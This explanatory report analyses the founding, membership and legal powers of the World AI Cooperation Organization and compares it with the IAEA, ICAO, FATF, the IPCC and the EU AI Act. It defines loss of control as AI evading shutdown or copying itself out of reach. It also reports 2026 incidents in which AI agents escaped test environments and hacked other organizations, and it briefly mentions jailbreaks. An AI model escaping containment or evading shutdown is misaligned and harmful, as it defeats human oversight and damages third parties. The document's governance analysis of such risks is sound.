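# Oversight Powers of the World AI Cooperation Organization

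## How the organization was proposed and founded

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental body with its seat in Shanghai. China proposed it in July 2025, and 29 states signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Under the agreement, its work is to coordinate policy, help countries gain AI skills and technology, and align standards. It does not oversee frontier AI (the most capable AI models and the companies that build them), and it has no power to inspect a developer, judge a model or penalize a breach. Its members could try to create such powers later, but nothing they have signed so far commits them to that.

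The World AI Cooperation Organization is separate from the similarly named World AI Conference (WAIC), a yearly event in Shanghai. Chinese leaders used the conference both to propose the organization and to announce its founding.

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model leaves the category when stronger ones appear. Private companies build most of these models. Magliveras (2026), a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean who has published a commentary on the founding agreement, makes the same point about AI development in general. This matters because WAICO's members are states. "Loss of control" means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It differs from misuse, where a system does what a malicious user wants, and from ordinary error. It could happen suddenly, if a system evaded shutdown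 or copied itself out of reach, or slowly, if people handed over so many decisions that switching the system off became too disruptive. Outsiders would struggle to see either coming because much of the evidence is in developers' training records and internal tests.

### From proposal to signature

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organization on 26 July 2025, in a speech opening that year's conference. The proposal followed two Chinese initiatives, the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 and a 2024 plan for AI capacity building in developing countries. According to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025), Li described global AI governance as fragmented and asked for a framework and rules with broad consensus. The risks he named were machine hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), deepfakes and the proliferation of AI. China Daily's account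 of the speech does not mention loss of control. On the same day, the conference adopted the Global AI Governance Action Plan, whose thirteen points cover safety as well as development.

Xi Jinping raised the proposal on 1 November 2025 at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders' meeting in Gyeongju, South Korea. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), which relays a report by the state news agency Xinhua, describes this as the first time China's top leader had presented the initiative at a multilateral summit. Xi hoped the organization would provide "public goods" on AI through cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technological standards. The founding agreement lists these three areas among the organization's functions in almost the same words.

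On 17 June 2026, at a Beijing press conference presenting a white paper on global governance, Chinese officials announced that they were speeding up preparations for the organization. Shanghai was still the tentative seat, according to CGTN (2026), China's international state broadcaster. Caixin Global, in an AI-generated digest of its own reporting, traces the faster pace to an event on AI capacity building that China and Zambia held at the UN headquarters in New York.

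A month later the agreement was ready for signature. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), which draws on Reuters, reports that no country had formally announced its membership before then. The order of events suggests China arrived with a largely finished text, though the course of the negotiations is not public and other governments may have shaped the text in private. Magliveras calls WAICO multilateral in nature but "devised and so far executed by one state".

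The signing ceremony took place in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before the conference. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. The other signatories sent senior officials. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), lists deputy prime ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan, Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs, and the deputy chief of staff of Russia's presidential office.

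UN Secretary-General António Guterres also attended, which gave the founding political support, but WAICO is not a UN agency. The ministry describes it as an independent organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, and Caixin Global places it outside the UN system. According to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat meets UN secretary-general* (2026), Wang met Guterres the next day and explained WAICO's purpose in terms of development. He said it would help countries of the Global South keep pace with AI and avert a new "intelligence divide". Guterres offered the UN's support.

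Xi announced the founding on 17 July, when he opened the conference. He presented WAICO as China's answer to the call of the Global South. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he called it "an important milestone in the history of AI development". According to Caixin Global, he pledged that China would improve its own laws, application standards and ethical guidelines to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable. Neither report mentions him giving WAICO a part in checking this.

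Guterres told the conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" and urged governments to recognize one another's standards for testing models, identifying risks and assigning liability. He did not present this as a task for WAICO. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan predicted that the organization could become a leading institution in the field and offered to host a regional office for Central Asia.

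### Who signed

The Chinese announcements in English name only some of the 29 original signatories. TNW, again citing Reuters, lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, 10 African countries and 12 Asian countries, which together with China make 29. Magliveras also names South Africa, Kenya and "most ASEAN members" (Association of Southeast Asian Nations), and Caixin Global's digest names Ethiopia and Cameroon. Belarus's Ministry of Communications and Informatization, in *The Republic of Belarus became a co-founder*, confirms that its own minister signed, and Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026) confirms that Brazil did too.

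Eight more states signed within about two weeks. Dominica's ambassador to China signed on 30 July. The next day Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed in the presence of China's assistant foreign minister, Liu Bin, and the ambassadors of Georgia and Tanzania signed separately. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) gives the list in English. CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) gives the same list in Chinese, using the name for Dominica and not the Dominican Republic.

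| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia and the Middle East | China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and eight others | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, South Africa and six others | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
| Americas | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela | Dominica |
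| Total | 29 | 8 |

These signatures add up to 37, yet on 9 November 2026 the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, spoke of 38 founding members. *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026), a Xinhua report, gives his figure without a list. The more likely explanation is that one more state signed between August and early November, though its identity remains unclear. A counting error is also possible, because the ministry's July statement mentions Wang's signature and then the representatives of 29 countries, and a reader could take China as a thirtieth. But Forum Macao and *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, both count China among the 29.

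### Signed, approved, not yet in force

A government that signs a treaty as a "founding member" endorses the text and shows that it means to join, but its signature usually does not yet bind it to the treaty's duties. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, it should still not act to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime.

The state consents to be bound later, when it has completed its procedures at home and formally notifies the other parties of its consent. Lawyers call this step ratification, acceptance or approval, depending on the treaty and the country, but the legal effect is the same. Once enough states have consented, the treaty enters into force, meaning that it starts to bind those states. An organization created by a treaty ordinarily begins to exist in law on the same date.

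States can take a long time to ratify a treaty after signing it, and some never do. The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights opened for signature in September 2024. The European Union signed it on 5 September 2024 and ratified it on 15 May 2026, about twenty months later, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Andorra, Iceland and Israel signed on the same day as the EU, and Georgia has also signed, but the database lists no ratification for any of the four. Georgia has since signed the WAICO agreement.

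China was the first country to bind itself to the WAICO agreement. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which handles treaties between the legislature's yearly sessions, approved it on 6 November 2026. Three days later Guo, the ministry's spokesman, presented the approval as proof of China's commitment to setting up the organization.

Russia followed within two weeks. Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed a government decree accepting the agreement, and the official legal portal published it on 18 November. Казаков (2026), in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*, a report for the Russian state broadcaster's news site, adds that Russia's foreign ministry is to notify the Chinese government. This suggests that China is the treaty's depositary, the state that collects the formal consents. It also means that the decree alone does not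 complete Russia's consent.

According to Magliveras, the agreement needs three ratifications. If acceptance counts alongside ratification, as it commonly does, the two approvals announced by late November 2026 leave it one short. Xi's announcement and Xinhua's headline in July therefore came before the agreement had taken legal effect. At the end of November, there was a signed agreement, a group of governments that had declared their intention to join, and preparatory work led by China. In his remarks on 9 November, Guo still described the organization as in preparation and promised to move it towards actual operation, with a focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South. He mentioned no session of the Council, the members' decision-making body, and no appointment to the Secretariat, the organization's permanent staff.

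### Which texts are public

Several of the documents are easy to find. China released the Action Plan in July 2025, and the foreign ministry's website has a Chair's Statement on the July 2026 conference and the high-level meeting held with it. China's and Russia's decisions approving the agreement are also public, but they are very short. The Standing Committee's decision, reproduced in Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), is a single sentence of approval and does not include the treaty text.

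The founding agreement is the most important document for oversight, but the official announcements only summarize it. Magliveras goes through it by article number, quoting some phrases and paraphrasing the rest. His account of the organization's purposes agrees with the shorter summaries by Sputnik and by the RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, in its note *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). All three include wider international cooperation, better access to AI technology, and safe and trustworthy AI.

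Magliveras's account still calls for some caution, because a paraphrase can blur the difference between what an organization "may" do and what it "shall" do. He also makes at least one error about a related treaty. He describes the Council of Europe convention as ratified by no one, three months after the date that the Dutch Treaty Database gives for the EU's ratification. This error does not discredit his reading of the organization's treaty, but it is a reason to rely more on the phrases he quotes and on the points that other accounts confirm.

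The Council's rules of procedure and financial regulations have yet to be written. Magliveras expects the rules to set out the Chairperson's responsibilities and the regulations to cover the details of members' contributions. The Council cannot adopt either until the agreement is in force and its members have met.

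## What counts as an oversight power

An oversight power is a legal power to obtain information about what states or companies do, to judge that conduct against a rule, or to act on a breach. When a body holds such a power, another party owes it a report, access to a site or a response to its findings. Collecting press reports about AI accidents or publishing an opinion on whether a model is dangerous requires no such power. A body without oversight powers relies on voluntary cooperation, and the developers with the most to hide have the most reason to refuse it.

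Oversight divides into five powers, and international bodies hold them in many combinations.

A reporting duty requires a state or company to send specified information, on a schedule or after an event such as an accident. For example, governments that accept full nuclear safeguards must declare their entire stock of certain nuclear materials, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026). The receiving body may only file the declaration. Because the reporter controls what goes into it, a false report can look the same as a true one.

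Monitoring is the regular collection of information about conduct, through reports or observation. The overseer chooses what to watch and does not have to reach a verdict. It can compare one year's figures with the next, ask about gaps, and consult satellite images or public records.

Assessment is an expert judgement of a risk, a model or a state's performance, and it need not be binding. Experts can assess a general risk, such as the chance that AI will help someone build a biological weapon, without anyone's cooperation. They can also assess a particular model, developer or national regulator. Only this second kind of assessment counts as oversight, because it requires someone to submit to the experts.

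Verification means using access to sites, systems or records to check independently that a report is true. A nuclear inspector counts the fuel rods instead of accepting the operator's figure. An AI inspector would run tests on the model itself or read the developer's training records. Governments and companies tend to resist verification more than the other powers because inspectors may see commercial or military secrets.

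A compliance role is a power to find that someone broke a rule and to attach a consequence, such as a fine, a ban, a suspension of voting rights, or a referral to a stronger body.

Each power needs a basis in law and some means of using it:

| Power | Mandate | Duty on states or companies | Access | Staff and money | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | A clause that names the recipient and the content | Report truthfully and on time | None beyond the report | A small office | A penalty or public notice for silence or falsehood |
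| Monitoring | Authority to collect information regularly | Answer follow-up questions | Records, or independent sources such as satellite images | Analysts, year after year | A formal query or public notice when information stops |
| Assessment of a state, company or model | Authority to judge, and a rule to judge by | Cooperate with the assessors | Documents and interviews, or the model itself | Experts independent of those they judge | A published result and a duty to respond |
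| Verification | A right of inspection | Admit the inspectors | Sites, systems and records | Trained inspectors, laboratories and secure data handling | A finding that the report was false or that inspectors could not confirm it |
| Compliance role | Authority to decide that a breach occurred | Accept the decision or carry out the remedy | Evidence from the other four powers | Lawyers and a body able to reach a decision | A fine, suspension, ban or referral |

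A body can have the legal authority for oversight but lack the practical means. Its treaty may grant a right of inspection while its budget pays for no inspectors. A well-staffed secretariat may also gather a good deal of information that governments could stop sending at any time. Outsiders supply the consequences more often than they supply the other requirements. Several of the bodies below cannot punish anyone, but their findings matter because banks, airlines or other governments act on them.

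### Coordination, capacity building and standard-setting

Coordination brings members' policies, rules or standards closer together by discussion and consent. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum, is an example. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (Resolution 79/325, 2025), governments and other participants meet for up to two days a year to share practices, and two co-chairs write a summary. Although the topics include safe AI systems and human oversight of them, no government has to report anything or answer for what it did since the last meeting. The United Nations' *FAQ* states that the forum is not a regulatory or enforcement body.

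Capacity building means training, technology access and advice that help states develop and govern AI. It can support oversight, because a country needs to be able to test AI models to regulate them. It differs from oversight because states have no obligation to accept the help. An adviser who finds that a ministry has no safety rules can recommend some, but the ministry does not have to adopt them.

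Standard-setting is harder to separate from oversight, since judging a company requires a rule and a standard can supply it. The European Union's 2024 AI Act separates the two. Under Article 55, a developer that complies with a European standard on the most capable models is presumed to have met the legal duties that the standard covers. A developer that follows neither the standard nor an approved code of practice must show the European Commission another adequate way of complying. The engineers who write the standard therefore influence the result a great deal, but they don't examine companies, which the Commission does under separate powers.

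### The atomic agency and the aviation organization

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the usual model for people who want a global AI inspectorate. Its Statute authorizes it to set up safeguards, which are checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Most states must accept safeguards under a separate treaty, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires them of countries without nuclear weapons. Each of these countries signs its own agreement with the agency and declares its nuclear material and facilities. Inspectors compare the records with what they find, using measurements, seals, cameras and samples.

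Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute (English text in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1974) sets out what follows a violation. Inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states. The Board calls on the state to remedy the breach and "shall report" it to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state still fails to act, the Board may cut off the agency's assistance or suspend the state's membership rights. Another clause obliges the agency to notify the Security Council of questions within the Council's competence. Unlike the Security Council, the IAEA cannot impose sanctions that bind every country.

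Iran's case shows how far practice can depart from these clauses. The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, but reporting the breach to the Security Council took a separate resolution, according to The Express Tribune (2026). The Board adopted that resolution fifteen months later, on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions and China, Russia and Niger voting against. It was the first such report on Iran in 20 years, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The "shall" of Article XII.C has in practice worked more like "may", the word used in the agency's model safeguards agreement. The Board also rarely finds non-compliance, and had done so in only six cases by 2022.

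Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the day after the June 2025 finding, and the United States joined in. Gauquelin and Zappei (2026) report in *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* that the IAEA has not entered key sites since the attacks. In a resolution, the agency's Board deplored Iran's failure to provide the information and access that inspectors need to verify material Iran had already declared (IAEA, 2026). The agency kept its legal power to verify but could no longer use it at those sites.

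The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil flight, checks governments instead of materials. Its founding treaty, the 1944 Chicago Convention, lets it adopt international safety standards. Article 38 requires states to notify ICAO when their rules differ from a standard. Verification came much later, through the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme, which the member states made compulsory in 1998.

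In an audit, ICAO sends a state's aviation authority a long set of questions about its laws, licensing and inspections of airlines. The authority answers with evidence, and auditors may visit to check the evidence. ICAO does not audit the airlines themselves. If auditors find an immediate danger, such as an authority that certifies airlines without examining them, ICAO records a "significant safety concern", tells the other member states and, if the problem persists, publishes the concern.

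Under Article 33 of the Convention, states must recognize one another's certificates only where the issuing country meets the minimum standards, so a government that reads a bad ICAO audit can restrict flights from that country. ICAO itself does not ground aircraft. A similar arrangement is possible for AI, in which an organization of states examines, without entering a laboratory, how each member supervises its developers.

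### Oversight without a treaty, and assessment without oversight

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. The G7 governments created it in 1989, and it has no founding treaty, but its members still undergo regular "mutual evaluations". Experts from other member countries review a country's laws, visit to interview officials and bankers, and rate the country on each of the 40 FATF Recommendations and on how well its system works in practice. The members then discuss and adopt the experts' report together, and FATF publishes it.

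FATF can place a country with serious weaknesses on one of two public lists. Countries on the "grey list" have promised to fix their problems under closer monitoring. For countries on the "black list", FATF calls on all jurisdictions to apply stricter checks and, in the worst cases, countermeasures. In 2025 the black list consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. Under the Recommendations, governments should make their banks apply extra checks when FATF asks for them, so a listing can raise the cost of ordinary payments for a whole economy.

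FATF fits the word "legal" in the definition of an oversight power only loosely, since no treaty obliges a member to admit the evaluators. It still counts as oversight because it has a written mandate that governments have endorsed, a fixed procedure, and a commitment that members must keep to remain in good standing. Without a treaty, the pressure to comply comes from the reaction of other governments and banks, and a country willing to accept the consequences can leave.

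The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is almost the opposite case. Two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, established it by formal decisions, and its reports carry great authority, but it oversees nobody. Its authors assess published research on climate change, and governments approve the main summaries line by line. It does not track whether countries keep their promises to cut emissions. Countries send their emissions data to the secretariat of the UN climate convention, where separate expert teams review them. The IPCC does help set standards by contributing the methods for counting emissions. In climate governance, several institutions share the functions that the IAEA largely combines in one.

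The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence follows the IPCC pattern. Resolution 79/325 created it in August 2025, with 40 experts who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Paragraph 1(a) tasks it with synthesizing existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts in one annual report that is policy-relevant but "non-prescriptive". Its remit excludes military uses of AI. No clause lets the Panel demand documents from companies or governments, and the UN says the Panel will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy.

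The Panel is more independent than the IPCC in one respect, because the UN does not review or approve its findings. Its funding is weaker, since the resolution asks the Secretary-General to support the Panel from existing budgets and invites voluntary contributions. The General Assembly may reconsider the Panel's terms in a review due in 2027.

The Panel's experts can still issue warnings. Their preliminary report of 1 July 2026 found that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, according to the United Nations (2026), but a developer who disagrees has no duty to reply. The United States voted against the Panel's membership in February 2026, while China voted in favour, as Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel* (2026) reported. The American vote deprived the Panel of political support but took away no right to information, because the Panel's limited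 mandate did not include one.

### The European Commission's powers over AI models

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has all five powers over general-purpose AI models. Developers of the most advanced models must notify it when they know they are building one. Under Article 55 they must also test these models, reduce any "systemic" risks (large-scale harm to health, security or society) and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It does so through its AI Office, and its powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* explains.

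The AI Act's main oversight powers are in four articles, cited here from the European Commission's online edition. Article 91 lets the Commission demand a developer's documentation and any further information it needs to judge compliance. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if that information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Act's own panel of scientists. Article 93 lets the Commission request safety measures or require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change them.

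The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows evaluators to request a model's source code, its weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine its behaviour) and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can order the company to switch off logging that would track the evaluators' work. It may appoint outside experts, after checking their ownership and contracts for ties to developers. In urgent cases, it may keep a model off the market on a preliminary finding of infringement, before opening formal proceedings.

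Companies can also be fined for withholding information or access. Article 101 of the EU AI Act sets the maximum at 3% of turnover, the same as for other breaches, although *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts it at 1%. Without the threat of a fine, the right to inspect would depend on the company's consent.

So far the Commission has used the milder end of this range. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a note on its help desk, it describes technical dialogues with developers as its "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue falls short. The first serious test came in the summer of 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and hacked other organizations. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. On 6 December it was still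 assessing the replies and had opened no formal proceedings. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that proceedings could begin in December or January.

One weakness is staffing. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the most capable models as small and the pool of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller, and cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff by 2030. Another weakness is scope, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Both hacking incidents happened during tests. According to Stanciuc, legal experts doubt that the Act covers them, while people familiar with the case think they could count as a failure of risk assessment. This matters especially for loss of control, because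 a model may be most dangerous before its release.

The Commission is also an unusual comparison for an international organization. EU member states have agreed that its decisions bind companies directly, and the size of the European market gives developers a reason to obey. Most intergovernmental organizations can address only their member governments, which then have to make their companies comply.

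| Body | Reporting duty | Monitoring | Assessment | Verification | Compliance role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Yes: states declare nuclear material | Yes | Yes, of each state | Yes: inspections | Partial: the Board finds breaches, suspends benefits and refers cases |
| ICAO | Yes: states notify differences from standards | Yes | Yes, of national aviation authorities | Yes: audits | Limited: it publicizes serious concerns, and other states act |
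| FATF | Yes: follow-up reports, without a treaty | Yes | Yes, by peers | Partial: visits that members have agreed to accept | Partial: public lists and calls for countermeasures |
| IPCC | No | No | Of risks only | No | No |
| UN Scientific Panel on AI | No | No | Of risks only | No | No |
| European Commission, for general-purpose AI | Yes: serious incidents and other information | Yes | Yes, of each model and developer | Yes: access to models, code and weights | Yes: fines, restriction, withdrawal and recall |

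### Three hard cases

A voluntary incident hotline, where developers can report dangerous failures in confidence, is a monitoring activity that involves no monitoring power. It gathers information about conduct, perhaps regularly, but nobody has to call. If a month passes without a call, the staff cannot tell whether nothing went wrong or nobody wanted to admit it, and they have no right to ask.

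A hotline counts as oversight only if someone has a duty to use it, as Article 55 of the AI Act obliges developers to report serious incidents, or if its operator has a right to demand answers. Hotlines without these powers can still do a lot of good. Aviation has learned much from confidential reports by pilots, and people may be more candid with a service that cannot punish them.

A shared test suite is a set of tests that members may run on AI models, for example to measure whether a model helps with cyberattacks. Christoph mentions a network of governments, including the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, that is developing shared approaches to evaluation. This work is coordination and standard-setting, and it becomes capacity building when experts train a member's officials to run the tests. It is not oversight by the organization that maintains the suite, because each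 member chooses whether to test, which model to test and whether to tell anyone the score.

If a national regulator has a legal right to examine models and uses the same test suite to do so, the regulator exercises oversight and the organization only supplies the tool. To exercise oversight itself, the organization would need verification authority, which would let it test models that developers had not volunteered, or at least a reporting duty that required members to run the suite and submit the results.

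A published ranking of members is the hardest case to classify. A low place might embarrass a minister or put off investors, and FATF's lists show that publicity can work as a sanction. But think tanks also rank countries without being considered regulators. FATF differs from a think tank because its members have agreed to be evaluated against known rules and must open their institutions to the evaluators, and no single member can veto the published result.

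A ranking counts as oversight, as an assessment power, when it judges members' conduct against a rule they have accepted and the organization may publish it over a member's objection. It does not have to carry a fine. A ranking that members can decline to join does not count, and neither does one built only from public statistics, because members have no obligation to the organization in either case. A table of which countries have the most computing power or the most AI graduates does not count either, because it measures capacity, and a state at the bottom has broken no rule. A similar table of which governments require developers to report dangerous failures would be a modest form of oversight if members had promised to require those reports.

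## What the founding agreement says the organization is for

The founding agreement gives WAICO four purposes and six functions, none of which is an oversight power. The closest is the purpose of addressing AI risks collectively, which is broad enough to cover loss of control and most other worries about frontier AI. But none of the functions gives WAICO the right to ask a government or a developer for anything.

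This verdict depends heavily on Magliveras's August 2026 commentary, the source of every article number and nearly every paraphrase of the treaty below. The fullest of the shorter accounts is *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European office that follows standardization in China. It cites a page for the agreement on the Digital Watch website. SESEC describes the same two organs and much the same aims, so the outline below is fairly reliable, though the exact verbs are less certain.

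### Goals, activities and rights

An organization's purposes are the goals its founders set for it, and its functions are the activities they authorize. Purposes have some legal weight, since the Vienna Convention requires a treaty's terms to be read in light of its object and purpose. But a purpose alone does not give an organization the right to inspect anything, so a health organization with the goal of ending malaria can still need permission to enter a hospital.

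The IAEA's founders drafted its Statute with inspections in mind. Article II sets the goal that the agency's help should not serve any military purpose. Article III authorizes the agency to run safeguards to reach that goal, and Article XII gives inspectors a right of access to places, data and people where safeguards apply. If any of these provisions were missing, the agency's lawyers would have to argue that the Statute implied it. In Magliveras's account of WAICO, the purpose concerning risk has only a goal, with no authorized activity or right of access to support it.

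The only obligation on members that he mentions is to pay their annual contributions, and he attaches no duty to any of the six functions. Members would still have to carry out the agreement in good faith, as parties to any treaty must. A member that set out to wreck a joint training programme might breach that general duty, but one that simply never sent a representative probably would not.

### Three purposes about access and cooperation

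One purpose is to develop and apply AI with a human-centric approach, so that it is available to all. Taken literally, this would make WAICO a developer of AI, but it more likely describes what the members hope to do together. "Human-centric" could in theory become a rule for judging AI systems, but it would need a definition first. A government that uses AI to detect welfare fraud and campaigners who want the system switched off could both call their position human-centric. Magliveras reports no definition and no body responsible for providing one.

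Another purpose is to expand international cooperation and jointly establish an open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment for AI development. The most likely target is export restrictions, such as American limits on who can buy advanced chips or use certain models. That would fit *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), in which Veronika Blablová of the Central European Institute of Asian Studies argues that Washington's rapidly changing policies, including its licences for foreign access to Anthropic's models, may make China look like the steadier partner. This purpose implies a judgement on how states behave, but the United States has not signed the agreement, and WAICO could do little more than complain about its restrictions.

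Bridging the AI divide is the clearest of the four purposes. WAICO is to promote greater access to AI technologies and services, which is capacity building. This purpose also affects what members are likely to understand by "governance". According to Blablová, WAICO frames AI safety and governance as the distribution of capabilities to states that lack them. On that view, the main problem is that some countries lack good models, and companies with dangerous models get less attention.

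### The six functions

**Matching supply and demand.** WAICO may build a platform that connects member states that need AI with those that can supply it. A health ministry looking for software to read X-rays could use it to find a supplier in another member state. A Xinhua report of 19 July 2026 on the organization's plans connects the platform with "AI Plus", a Chinese label for bringing AI into ordinary industries, and with cooperation in science and industry. No member has to offer or buy anything. The platform's staff would learn something about who supplies whom, but only from what participants chose to enter.

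**Capacity building.** WAICO may strengthen international cooperation on AI skills and infrastructure. Xinhua says it would do this through policy exchanges, technical cooperation, staff training and joint research. According to Blablová, Xi has already announced training and seminars for developing countries, cooperation centres with other regions and an AI-powered weather warning system. She thinks WAICO seems mostly to bring together things China already does with individual countries. A country whose regulators were trained this way would not have to report their later findings to WAICO.

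The WAICO function that matters most for frontier AI is aligning and coordinating members' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. WAICO may also build policy consensus, share best practices and promote interoperability, so that systems from different suppliers can work together. Members could use this function to agree on a common safety test for new models, or on what counts as a serious incident. Either agreement would be valuable because regulators in different countries can't easily compare results without shared terms.

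Governments can agree on a rule without following it. Magliveras reports no requirement that WAICO's members disclose departures from a common standard, as ICAO's members must. Without one, WAICO's staff might not know which governments had written an agreed rule into law. Sharing best practices would not reliably provide this information, because each government chooses which examples to share.

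Magliveras considers what would follow if WAICO produced "hard law", meaning legally binding rules, perhaps in the form of principles and guidelines that need no new treaty. He raises this as a possibility and cites no article that gives the organization such a power. Even if WAICO could make binding rules, it might have nobody entitled to collect evidence of whether members follow them. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, has bound its parties since 1975 not to develop or stockpile biological weapons, and it still has no inspectorate.

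**Science and open source.** WAICO may strengthen cooperation in AI science and technology and encourage joint work on an open-source ecosystem. For AI models, "open" usually means that the developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba already do this on a large scale, as the economist Alicia García Herrero notes in the CEIAS collection. This function does not require members' companies to publish anything.

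Open release makes some assessment easier, because outside researchers can test a published model without asking the developer's permission. It also makes recall nearly impossible, because copies remain on other people's computers. Blablová adds that studies have found some leading Chinese models more vulnerable than comparable Western ones to "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's safeguards. She thinks WAICO could make AI safer by encouraging more rigorous testing of Chinese and other models. That seems right, and it would matter more as these models spread, but a developer in a hurry can ignore encouragement.

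WAICO may promote global AI governance and convergence with the process "within the U.N. framework". Magliveras finds this reference noteworthy because he thinks the UN has done little of substance to regulate AI. The process includes yearly General Assembly resolutions on AI and sustainable development, and the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the Pact for the Future that the Assembly adopted in September 2024. It also includes the UN's scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026. None of these has an oversight power, so convergence with them would not give WAICO one.

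To "promote global AI governance" usually means to argue for it or to help others carry it out. Members could use this function to campaign for a global inspectorate at the UN, but that would not make WAICO the inspectorate. The phrase is loose, however, and a government that wanted a broader role for WAICO would probably quote it.

**Cooperating with other organizations.** WAICO may work with other international organizations, for instance by sharing research, running joint training or attending one another's meetings. Nearly every intergovernmental body has a similar function. Another organization could pass WAICO information about AI developers, but only if it held that information and had the right to share it. Xinhua reports only that WAICO's members will "explore" cooperation with the UN and with other international and regional bodies.

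| Function | What it amounts to | What it would need to become oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Matching supply and demand | Capacity building, through access to technology | A condition that suppliers submit safety tests before they offer a model |
| Capacity building | Capacity building | A duty on members to let the organization rate their regulators |
| Aligning strategies, rules and standards | Coordination and standard-setting | A duty to report national rules and explain departures from the common ones |
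| Science and open source | Coordination and capacity building | A right to examine models that developers have not released |
| Supporting the UN process | Coordination | A UN oversight scheme with a role for WAICO, and members' consent to that role |
| Cooperating with other organizations | Coordination | Access to other bodies' findings, and a duty on members to respond to them |

### The purpose of addressing AI risks

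The remaining purpose offers the most support for an oversight role. In Magliveras's rendering, WAICO's members are to address AI risks, challenges and impacts collectively while promoting AI that is safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy. SESEC uses the slightly stronger phrase "mitigating risks".

There is a decent case for reading this purpose broadly. It doesn't list the risks it covers, so it isn't limited to the deepfakes and false outputs that Li Qiang named in 2025. Loss of control is an AI risk in any ordinary sense of the words. "Collectively" suggests that members will act together, beyond each looking after its own territory. Because it is hard to address a danger you haven't been told about, a lawyer could argue that members who accepted the goal must also have accepted some sharing of information, at least about accidents that cross borders.

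The stronger argument is that the risk purpose does not create oversight powers. An oversight clause has to specify who must disclose what, and to whom. The risk purpose specifies none of this. It sets no threshold for a dangerous model and does not distinguish a frontier developer from a small firm that sells chatbots to shops. "Address" is also a broad verb, and ministers often address a risk by holding a conference on it. Even "mitigate" would not change much, since each government could mitigate risks under its own law and tell the others as much as it liked.

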